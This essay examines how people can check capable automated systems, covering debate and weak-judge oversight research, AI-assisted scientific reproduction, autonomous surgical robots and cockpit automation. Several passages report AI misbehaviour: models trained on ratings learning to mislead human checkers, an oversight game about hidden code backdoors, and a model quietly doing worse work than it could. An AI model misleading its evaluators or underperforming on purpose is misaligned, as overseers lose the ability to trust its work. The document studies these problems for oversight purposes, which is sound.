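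Another method is debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two strong models a story and had them argue for rival answers to a question about it. The judges could not read the story, but they could see quotations that software had matched to the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, up from 48%.

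These judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting it. People who oversee a very capable system may instead be unable to follow its reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks in which the judge had all the information but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate gave mixed results on these tasks compared with letting the judge answer alone.

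How well a judge can oversee a system depends heavily on the gap in ability between them. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had models of different ability play games in which one tries to oversee another. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on Elo, the chess rating scale. A chess player with that lead would expect to score about 91% against the weaker one. Even with a chain of intermediate overseers, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and 10.0% in a game about finding a backdoor hidden in code. The rates fell further as the gap grew. The games assume an opponent that is trying to win, so these figures are too pessimistic for a system that makes honest mistakes.

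Honest mistakes also get harder to spot as systems improve. In tests of 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 sets of problems, model judges detected weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors. Strong models make fewer errors, but their errors tend to look more like correct work.

Training can unintentionally make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings that rewarded convincing answers, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training increased the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems, but did not make the models better at the tasks. This supports Wentworth's warning about training on human ratings. The time limit probably increased the effect, though many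 professionals who check AI work are also short of time.

### What a biologist caught

Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, studied checking in real scientific work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read published papers, write code to repeat their computations, and run it on FABRIC, a network of research computers at 35 sites. Researchers reviewed the model's plans and results. The papers covered internet traffic control, simulations of molecules, and the genetics of how a bacterium copes with stress.

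In the genetics case, the model wrote all 27 scripts and completed a ten-stage analysis, but at first it ran some analyses on cut-down data, which made the results statistically meaningless. It also misdescribed what some groups of genes do and chose unsuitable statistical tests. A biologist corrected these mistakes. The team thinks people without such expertise would probably have accepted several of them as valid. That is plausible, because an unsuitable test still produces a normal-looking result.

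After the corrections, the results supported six of the original study's eight conclusions and partly supported a seventh. They contradicted the eighth, apparently because the public data lacked one of the bacterial strains.

The study had no comparison group without a biologist, so the claim about what people would have accepted is the team's judgement. Its experts also knew the work unusually well. Berent Aldikacti, who led the original genetics study, co-wrote the new one, and the original study's authors reviewed the results. A biologist new to the analysis might have caught fewer mistakes.

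The arrangement seems to have saved a lot of time, even with a biologist involved. The genetics case took about 10 hours of researchers' attention, compared with an estimated 60 by hand. The researchers based that estimate on their memory of similar work, and they warn that it may be too high. Heidari and Mohseni would let scientists delegate most checks of this kind if they already understand the work. The FABRIC study gives some support both for allowing this and for requiring that understanding.

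### What reviewers can check in AI science

Most papers by "AI scientists", systems that carry out research largely on their own, will not get a reviewer as well placed as Aldikacti. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed what 24 such systems, most of which do research on AI, give a reviewer to work with. The developers of 83% had released the code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to repeat a particular run, and only 38% had reported any check that the findings were new.

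Nine of the 24 systems (38%) could run experiments, interpret them and choose the next ones in a continuous loop. Only one of the nine had an outside check within the loop, a physical measurement, and that system was older than today's language-model agents. The sample is small, and the survey's coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about what developers had released. Still, more evidence would be easy to collect, because keeping a log costs far less than running the experiments.

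Ding and colleagues conclude that an AI discovery is trustworthy when the test for it doesn't rely on the model's own judgement. FunSearch, a system that has made advances in mathematics, runs each program it proposes and scores the result. ChemCrow is a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it judged its own work.

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, likewise found that AI produces research faster than it can show that the research is correct. One system wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. In that time, a reviewer who needed a full day for each paper would have finished nine. Kong and colleagues also note that AI-written code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm, so a reviewer learns little by checking only that the code runs.

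### Which research people can judge

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, has tried to work out which research people can evaluate well enough to automate. He focuses mainly on AI alignment research, but his distinctions apply elsewhere. The easiest tasks to evaluate are those where success means raising a number, such as the speed of a chip. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging it, because they can find out from experiments when they are wrong. Formal proof gives a similarly firm check where it applies.

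He is more worried about conceptual research, where often the only way to evaluate an argument is for people to think about it. Experts in AI alignment disagree about which existing work is any good, which suggests that thinking about it is a weak test. Medicine has such questions too. A trial can show that a drug adds three months to a patient's life and causes severe nausea, but not whether the extra months are worth the nausea.

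Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate or AI critics to learn when these lead people to the right answer. But such experiments need questions with known answers, and a method that works on those may fail on questions where nobody knows the answer. Researchers could still discard the methods that fail on the known questions.

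Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge work by its content alone. A reader who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how. Scientists usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do good research, so they can check the results less thoroughly. They may not have that reason with an AI. Carlsmith considers both systems that merely learn to please their evaluators and systems that deliberately sabotage research or hold back their best work.

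In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without indicating this. When the result is a number, people can detect this by comparing the model's scores on similar tasks. When work is hard to grade, a poor result looks the same whether the problem was difficult or the model did less than it could. A hospital that received a mediocre surgical plan would have this problem, but it could test the model by mixing in cases that already have a good plan, provided the model cannot identify them.

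## What autonomous surgery has shown so far

A surgeon who receives a plan from a machine has time to check it for mistakes. When a robot operates by itself, a mistake can reach the tissue within seconds, so the robot's ability to correct itself matters a lot. The most detailed evidence comes from the gallbladder robot. Kim and colleagues described its control system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H), in *Science Robotics* in July 2025.

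### How SRT-H works

SRT-H has two layers. The upper layer, a planner, decides what to do next and puts it into words. The lower layer, a controller, turns those words into movements of a da Vinci robot's arms.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner looks at the five latest frames from the endoscope (the surgical camera) every three seconds. It then produces three things:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube";
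- a correction flag, which is a yes or no to whether something needs correcting;
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right".

The controller receives the task instruction if the flag is "no" and the correction instruction if it is "yes". It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and from a small camera on each of the robot's wrists, and generates about two seconds of movement. In one of the team's videos, the clipping tool closes in on both tubes when it should clip only one. The planner issues a correction, and the tool moves until it has a single tube between its jaws.

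SRT-H learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident gave the demonstrations, although news reports usually say that the robot learned from videos of surgeons. In some, the assistants deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then showed how to get back. The correction flag was "yes" for these recordings and "no" for the rest. SRT-H can recover from many mistakes because people had shown it how to recover from similar ones.

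Recovering from failed steps matters more as an operation gets longer. A robot that completed each step 95% of the time and could not recover from a failure would get through 17 steps in a row only about 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷).

### The test on eight gallbladders

The team tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. The robot had to grasp the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips on one tube and cut it, and then do the same to the other tube. Nine of the 17 steps were grasping, clipping or cutting. In the other eight, the instrument returned to its starting position so that people could load a new clip or change the tool, as a surgical nurse would.

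SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight organs without human correction. It can also take spoken corrections, and it learned from some of these during development. Compared with an expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, but took nearly 41% longer. The team modified the tools for that comparison so that they did not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs.

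The planner correctly identified the next step 97% of the time and whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction, from 18 kinds of movement, only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because most wrong corrections do little harm. If an arm moves left when it should have moved right, the planner can detect this three seconds later and try again, but it can't undo a cut to the wrong tube. Kim and colleagues say they built the system to recover from small, non-critical mistakes, and the three recoveries they filmed (the two tubes, a clip applier that overshot and a missed grasp) were all from such mistakes.

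The disturbances were also mild, consisting of new starting positions and dyed tissue. The red dye looked like blood and, according to Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*, obscured the surrounding tissue. The model had not been trained on tissue that looked like this, so its success is evidence that it did not depend on the tissue looking familiar. But unlike blood from an active bleed, dye doesn't well up again after the robot clears it, and the organ doesn't die if the robot is slow.

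The robot also depended on a good camera view. In an experiment without the wrist cameras, it succeeded in seven of nine attempts at three of the steps, according to figures in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025).

### What people had done beforehand

SRT-H did not operate on a patient, so it had no bleeding, breathing or anaesthetic to manage. The university's release, which Healthcare in Europe reprinted as *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help*, nevertheless said the robot had operated on a "lifelike patient". SRT-H also did only the middle of the operation. It did not free the tubes from the surrounding tissue beforehand or peel the gallbladder off the liver afterwards.

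Surgeons largely decide what is safe to cut while they are freeing the tubes. The most feared error in this operation is to mistake the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, for the gallbladder's duct and cut it. To avoid this, surgeons clear away tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. They call this the critical view of safety.

Hansen and colleagues explain that people exposed the duct and artery by hand on the organs used for training. They excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. One robot arm then held each organ upright and still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking. The robot's instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube", which are usually the duct and the artery. When the anatomy is normal and someone has already exposed it, the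 robot can follow these instructions without knowing which tube carries bile.

### STAR, and what changes in a living animal

Axel Krieger, who led the gallbladder work, had earlier helped develop the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, which sews two ends of bowel together. In 2022 it did this in living pigs by keyhole surgery. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, STAR operated on four pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did. It still often had to correct itself. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that it placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in live animals.

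STAR handled living, moving tissue, which SRT-H has not done, but it relied much more on its engineers. It used a special endoscope that builds a three-dimensional image and follows near-infrared markers on the tissue. Its software calculated where each stitch should go, and hand-written rules took it from one step to the next. A surgeon approved the plan before the robot carried it out. SRT-H works from ordinary colour video and learned its movements from examples. A robot that could do this and also handle living, moving tissue would be a considerable advance on either.

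In 2025 the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced what it called the first live-animal tests of a robot automating multiple surgical tasks. The robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The researchers used stomach tissue from pigs and one live pig, though MedTech Spectrum's headline, "Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery", makes this sound like a trial in patients.

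The Seoul team of Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) came closer to joining the two approaches in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, and trained a system to imitate them. It then completed the operation in three of four other rabbits, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument. It was in control for only 66 seconds in total. In the fourth rabbit, a safety program stopped one arm because its joints had started in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

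The team does not claim full autonomy, because the surgeon placed the instruments, could take over at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the system which of four phases the operation had reached. Software was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guesses would. SRT-H's planner also has to keep track of the operation, and it did so very well on removed organs. But the Seoul software failed when the team moved it to a different endoscope, so SRT-H's 97% may not carry over to living patients either.

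The Seoul team first trained some versions of the system on rabbit cadavers, but this made almost no difference once the system had plenty of recordings from live animals. Yee and colleagues conclude that a robot for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. They also found that how closely the system imitates a surgeon is a poor guide to its safety. As they let more of the vision network adapt to the recordings, the system's movements matched the surgeon's more closely, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained dangerously at its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

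Living animals are harder to operate on partly because they breathe. In the humanoid robot's operations on pigs, Liang and colleagues found that breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept shifting the points where the instruments entered the body. The surgeon controlling the robot could adjust for this, but an autonomous robot has to detect the shifts and adjust by itself.

Researchers have also begun to work on bleeding. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that finds an injury, sucks away the blood and seals the wound with heat under human supervision. The team tested it on a spleen outside the body, pumping fluid through the organ to make it bleed. This is much closer to a real emergency than a test with red dye, though the bleeding was planned and the robot had no other task.

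### What robots do by themselves in patients

When operating on people, robots act alone only in narrow ways. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI is enabling robots to assist in surgery* (2025) describes a robotic camera that follows the surgeon's hands, so nobody else has to hold it. The AquaBeam water jet follows a treatment map that a person marked on a scan. Much of the commercial progress is still in tools that help the surgeon. Nordqvist reports that Intuitive's newest da Vinci received European clearance in September 2026 for force feedback, which lets the surgeon feel how hard the instruments are pressing.

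Some websites have reported a fully autonomous operation on a person in 2026, but such reports are not evidence unless a hospital, journal or regulator confirms them.

Even careful writers can give the wrong impression of how autonomous surgical robots are. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a column in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, Jacobs (2026) writes that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously, but doesn't mention that the organs came from pigs and were outside the body. He also puts robot-assisted surgery at level 4, which no robot in the count of US clearances had reached. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, places most commercial systems at level 0.

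### General models in the operating room

SRT-H and STAR are specialised systems, and a general model could take over their work only if it could recognise what the camera shows. Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI*, tested this ability by having models identify the instruments visible in neurosurgery, a task that sounds easy. Models with billions of parameters fell short even after extensive training on the task. Larger models and longer training brought diminishing improvements, and some difficulties persisted across quite different model designs.

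Chicago Booth's *Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, an account of this research, says that large amounts of general data weaken surgical AI. That goes further than the study, which found diminishing but still positive gains. The result fits Cummings's view that machines are likely to fail at perception, but it can't establish a lasting limit, because the study dates from March and stronger general models have come out since.

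A later benchmark, *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026), gave general models specialised software tools for analysing surgical video. With the same prompts, all five models in the main comparison got better at detecting instruments and recognising actions. Some also got better at judging a surgeon's skill and whether the surgeon had reached the critical view of safety, but others got worse. Most of the 16 models in the wider benchmark were open, and the others included small commercial models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best current systems may do better. Still, the models had most trouble with the judgement that people had already made for SRT-H.

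The Seoul team also adapted a broader model, GR00T-H, to appendix removal. Other researchers had trained it on data from many medical robots. In 16 simulated operations, GR00T-H never got as far as closing an instrument on the tissue at the right place, while the team's own design did so in 13. The comparison was somewhat unfair because only the team's design received information about the phase of the operation.

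### What surgeons want

Surgeons who have taken a public position mostly welcome more capable robots but want a surgeon to stay in charge. The group at King's College London expects robots to become steadily more autonomous and surgeons to move towards supervising and making high-level decisions. Prokar Dasgupta, the group's lead author, says in *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery* that people "must continue to be the chief decision-makers", because safe surgery needs a clear chain of authority. This argument is as much about responsibility as skill, so making robots more skilled would not fully address it.

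Jacobs, who gives his own view and not the College's, worries mainly about trust. He thinks patients must know who or what is operating and who will answer for a bad outcome, and he wants the profession to set standards before the technology spreads, as aviation did. SAGES (2025), a US society of gastrointestinal surgeons, has a similar concern about the surgeon-controlled robots already in use. In its white paper on robotic gallbladder removal, the society draws on surgeons' experience of moving from open to keyhole surgery and considers whether the robots meet established principles for operating safely.

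Lahat, a surgeon at Rambam hospital in Israel, raised a more practical objection after SRT-H appeared. In American Friends of Rambam's *Rambam expert on autonomous robotic surgery study*, he points out that a patient's heart may fail during an operation, so a surgeon must be ready to step in and finish. He also imagines fewer surgeons overseeing several operations at once. These two ideas are hard to combine, because a surgeon who has taken over one operation cannot rescue the patient in another.

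### The decision not to cut

SRT-H's recoveries are good evidence that a specialised system can correct some of its own slips without general understanding. In each case the goal stayed the same and the robot only had to resume working toward it. Surgeons sometimes have to give up the goal. When scarring hides the ducts, a surgeon may stop and call a colleague, convert to open surgery, or leave part of the gallbladder behind because removing it all would be too dangerous.

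None of these experiments tested whether a robot can detect when it should stop. SRT-H's planner chooses from 17 surgical steps and a list of small movements, and the steps do not include "stop" or "ask for help". STAR's surgeon approved the plan before the robot began. The program that stopped the Seoul robot responded to the position of the robot's joints and had no information about the rabbit's condition. Eight successes are too few to show that a robot is safe enough for patients, and even thousands more on organs with normal anatomy would not show whether it can detect when it should stop.

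A good first test would be to mix the organs that Hansen and colleagues excluded with normal ones and count how often the robot refused to cut. If the robot had practised on crossed arteries, a good score would show only that a specialised system can learn one reason to stop. To test general understanding, researchers would need to include dangers that were not in its training.

They could not responsibly create many such dangers in living animals, so they would probably use simulators. Current simulators tend to make the robot look more capable than it is. The one in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* learned from surgical video how tissue and instruments behave, and on stitching tasks it overestimated real success rates by an average of 14 percentage points. Sometimes it showed a needle jumping into a gripper that had missed it. When the developers trained it only on successful attempts, the overestimate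 rose to about 33 points, so a simulator for emergencies would need many recordings of operations going wrong.

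## What automated flight has shown so far

Aviation, unlike autonomous surgery, has many real emergencies to learn from, and investigators have published detailed reports on what failed and what the crews did. Some of these reports help show whether a machine would have needed general understanding to cope.

### What an autopilot does

An autopilot holds an aircraft to targets that a pilot sets. If the pilot selects 10,000 feet, the autopilot compares that figure with the measured altitude many times a second. It raises the nose when the aircraft is too low and levels off as the gap closes. It controls the heading similarly, by banking the wings. A flight management computer can supply a series of targets, so an airliner can cross an ocean with nobody touching the controls.

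An autopilot has no information about why the pilot wants 10,000 feet, and will hold that altitude even if there is a 12,000-foot mountain ahead. The pilots and a separate warning system have to watch for the mountain. In Cummings's terms, an autopilot works at the level of skill. When its sensors disagree or the aircraft goes beyond its limits, it disconnects and the pilots must fly. That handover went fatally wrong on Air France 447 in 2009.

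Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s by following radio beams from the runway. But the pilots choose the runway, lower the wheels and decide whether to continue.

### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland takes over those choices as well. It works in five steps:

1. It starts when someone presses the button, when the pilot has not touched the controls for some time, or when the cabin loses pressure.
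2. It selects an airport, using data on distance, runway length, weather and fuel.
3. It flies there, avoiding high ground, and broadcasts its plans on the emergency frequency and the airport's own.
4. It lowers the flaps and wheels and lands.
5. It brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the first emergency. On December 20, 2025, two pilots were flying a twin-engined King Air out of Aspen, Colorado, without passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged by itself and began flying the plane to an airport near Denver. The pilots left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed, but they stayed ready to take over until the plane landed.

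Autoland wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. It had detected low cabin pressure but could not determine that the pilots were awake and had chosen not to intervene. The mistake did little harm, because the controller cleared the King Air to use any runway and kept other aircraft away, as he would have done for an unconscious crew.

Autoland works without understanding because many different emergencies call for the same response. A heart attack, a stroke and a lack of oxygen all leave an aircraft without a pilot able to fly it, and the aircraft should then land at the nearest suitable airport. One landing with two capable pilots watching is only modest evidence of the system's reliability. The operator also described the system as all or nothing, so the crew could not let it fly while they corrected its messages.

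### A system that answers the controller

Autoland announces what it will do but cannot follow a controller's instructions. Merlin Pilot, which the Boston company Merlin is developing, can follow them. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) explains that one part of the system interprets spoken instructions and generates replies. This part also turns instructions about heading, altitude and speed into commands for a second part, which directs the aircraft.

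A CNN reporter flew with the system in a small Cessna Caravan in 2026. Someone acting as a controller gave an instruction, and the system replied over the radio in a computerised voice. The aircraft began its turn when the test pilot approved it by saying "Authorize", and he could take the controls at any time.

Instructions of this kind make up only a small part of what pilots hear. Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023) covers tests of an earlier version in Alaska, in which the pilots did the talking on the radio. On 12 flights, the radio carried 453 messages for the aircraft, and 37 of them called for a change such as a new heading or altitude. Others were questions for the crew or warnings to look out for another aircraft.

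The system made 40 of 41 takeoffs and 39 of 41 landings normally. The pilots took over the other two landings because of strong crosswinds. In one case the controller had reported a wind far above the system's limits, which a simple rule could have caught. In the other, the airport's automatic weather station had reported almost no crosswind, but ten feet above the runway the pilots saw the aircraft drifting too far and took control. After landing, they estimated 15 knots from the windsock. A specialised system could also have dealt with this, since it can measure its own drift, but only if an engineer had given it a rule for abandoning the landing.

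New Zealand's regulator has accepted the test evidence for the two main parts of Merlin Pilot, which leaves one stage before final approval, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026). It has also agreed with Merlin on how to assess the software that processes speech. A rival company, Reliable Robotics, avoids the need to assess such software by keeping the autopilot on throughout the flight and leaving the radio to a person on the ground.

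Merlin's technology chief, Tim Burns, describes the civil plan as "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit" in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights* (2026). *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026) reports a bolder military plan, in which the company will demonstrate an evacuation flight in Morocco with simulated patients, no pilot on board and no continuous control from the ground. If communications fail, the aircraft is meant to continue along its authorised route. People would authorise the route in advance instead of each turn, so they would have to foresee more of what could go wrong.

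### One pilot instead of two

Aircraft makers have proposed a smaller step for airliners, called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. In the EASA-sponsored study *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared eMCO with normal two-pilot flying in many situations, from routine radio calls to fires. They drew on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In the experiments, the second pilot was away for up to two and a half hours.

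The study found no adequate replacement for three things that the second pilot does:

| The second pilot's task | Possible replacement | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the other pilot is ill, confused or asleep | Cameras and sensors, or visits from cabin crew | Sensors miss signs that a colleague would notice, visits leave gaps, and cargo flights have no cabin crew |
| Checking the other pilot's decisions | Software for predictable tasks, with the pilot checking the rest alone | Software cannot check every decision, and people miss their own mistakes |
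| Helping at once in an emergency | Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |

In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made an error in choosing an airport, and it was not corrected until the other pilot came back. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the resting pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask within that time.

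The study concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate equal safety, which is a weaker claim than that the arrangement is dangerous. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems that would support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise, although few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further than the study, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety.

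EASA now plans to focus on introducing new cockpit technology while keeping two pilots on board, and to consider smaller crews only if that technology proves its worth. Members of the US Congress have directed that FAA funding not support smaller crews on airline flights, according to AVweb's *Merlin Plans Autonomy System For Large Cargo Aircraft*.

In a companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out that an airliner with only one pilot for the whole flight would have to be able to fly itself almost completely, because the pilot might collapse just after takeoff. They cite American figures from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with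 one pilot. These figures are good evidence for having a backup, but the backup might not need general understanding, since Autoland does much the same job.

According to the study, a lone pilot would be most valuable for making decisions when something unforeseen happens, and present automation lacks the critical thinking and grasp of context that a trained pilot brings to emergencies. The study offers little direct evidence for this, but some well-known accidents can be used to test it.

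### Landing on the Hudson

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the checklist for losing both engines was written for aircraft above 20,000 feet, and the crew had time to complete only about a third of it. Sullenberger started a small generator in the tail well before the checklist called for it, which kept the flight controls fully powered.

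To do the same, a machine would have had to determine that the engines would not recover, how far the aircraft could glide and what lay within that distance. It could have calculated the gliding distance and used a map to find what lay within it. Some single-engined aircraft already have systems that guide the pilot to an airport within gliding range after an engine failure. If engineers had included wide rivers on the map, a specialised system could probably have chosen the Hudson. They could have thought of this because landing on water was already a known procedure.

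A machine might have had a better option because it could have turned sooner. In the Board's simulations, pilots who turned for an airport immediately reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts, while an attempt that began after a 35-second delay failed. But heading for a runway that pilots reached only about half the time was risky over a crowded city. The machine's designers would have had to specify how to weigh a possible return to the airport against a survivable landing on water.

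### Qantas 32

In November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris cut wiring in the left wing and punctured fuel tanks. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings and procedures on their screens.

The pilots did not follow every instruction. They ignored the computer's instruction to transfer fuel because they knew that the wing was leaking. The program that calculates landing distances gave no answer at first. After the pilots reconsidered their inputs, it showed that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. Before landing, they tested how well the damaged aircraft could manoeuvre. Once it had stopped, fuel was leaking near the hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. The pilots kept the passengers on board while firefighters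 dealt with the danger, because evacuating down the slides was also risky.

To handle Qantas 32, a machine would have had to work out that one explosion had caused dozens of warnings, and that a normally correct procedure might now make things worse. Better sensors might not have been enough, because the debris had cut wires that carried sensor readings. Engineers could write a response for any one combination of damage, but there are far too many to cover. Qantas 32 is therefore much better evidence of the need for general understanding than the Hudson landing, although nobody knows whether the aircraft would have crashed if the crew had simply followed the computer's instructions.

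Some of the understanding could come from people who were not flying the aircraft. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two for a routine assessment, and they had well over an hour to think. In an emergency this slow, a specialised system could keep the aircraft steady while experts on the ground or a general model worked on the problem. This would require a working radio link or a general model on board, and an autopilot that could still fly the aircraft. On Qantas 32, the autopilot disconnected repeatedly during the approach, and the captain landed by hand.

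### The 737 MAX

AVweb's *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?* asks whether an AI pilot would have done better than people in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. Both planes had a program called MCAS that was supposed to push the nose down when it was too high, which it judged from a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

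MCAS could have avoided this without thinking like a pilot, by comparing the readings from the sensors on each side of the aircraft. On the Ethiopian flight, the two differed by about 59 degrees. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and does not activate MCAS if the readings disagree. It was the people who designed and approved the original system who lacked understanding, because they had not properly foreseen what a false reading would do or how pilots would react.

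The crashes are also evidence both for and against relying on human pilots. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The next day's crew did not switch it off. Boeing had not told either crew that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots did switch off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the controls enough by hand.

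Extra sensors do not fully solve the problem. In 2014 two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions. The flight computers used the two matching readings and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots held it level by pulling back on the stick, consulted engineers on the ground and switched off some of the equipment supplying the false readings. A specialised system could have caught this fault too, by comparing the sensor readings with the angle expected from the aircraft's speed and weight, but only if an engineer had anticipated that two sensors could fail in the same way.

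### How many accidents people cause and prevent

Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Ambrosi, the pilots' union president, answered that technology can never replace pilots, but gave no figure for how many accidents pilots prevent.

George has a point, because a machine does not get tired or distracted, and even a modest reduction in human error would save lives. However, his figure does not mean that replacing pilots would prevent 80% of accidents. Investigators often blame human error when a crew fails to rescue an aircraft from a technical fault, but a machine might also fail to rescue it. The figure also leaves out most of the faults that crews handle successfully, because these usually do not end in an accident.

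Suppose that 10 million flights produce ten accidents, eight of them caused by pilots' mistakes. A machine that made none of those mistakes would prevent those eight accidents. But if it crashed once in every million flights in a situation that pilots would have handled, it would cause ten new ones. Replacing the pilots would then raise the total from ten to twelve.

Ambrosi's side has some evidence of how often pilots help. An FAA-sponsored working group reported in 2013 that airline crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. Most of these faults were minor and had a checklist, so the figure greatly overstates how many accidents pilots prevent. It also doesn't show how many of the faults a machine could have handled.

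EASA's plan to try new systems alongside two pilots could produce better figures for both sides. Airlines could record each time the pilots overruled the system and each time the system caught one of their mistakes. Investigators could then replay those moments in a simulator to find out which would have ended in an accident.

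## How much testing could replace understanding

Airlines that tried a new system alongside two pilots would build up a track record for it. When nobody can explain how a system works, its track record is most of the evidence that it is safe. Statisticians can calculate exactly how long that record has to be in the simplest case, in which the system has never failed.

### What a run of successes shows

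Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, testers can rule out any value of p that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. This is what they mean by 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies

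(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a system that had handled 500 prescriptions without a mistake might still make a mistake in about one of every 170.

For the eight gallbladders on which SRT-H succeeded, the formula gives an upper limit of 31% on the failure rate. A robot that failed three operations in ten would complete eight in a row about 6% of the time, so the experiment cannot rule out a failure rate that high.

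A more useful standard for a surgical robot is the rate at which surgeons injure the bile duct when removing a gallbladder. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies and found 18,259 injuries in about 6.5 million operations, or 0.28%. A robot would need to complete about 1,000 operations without an injury to rule out a rate above 0.3%.

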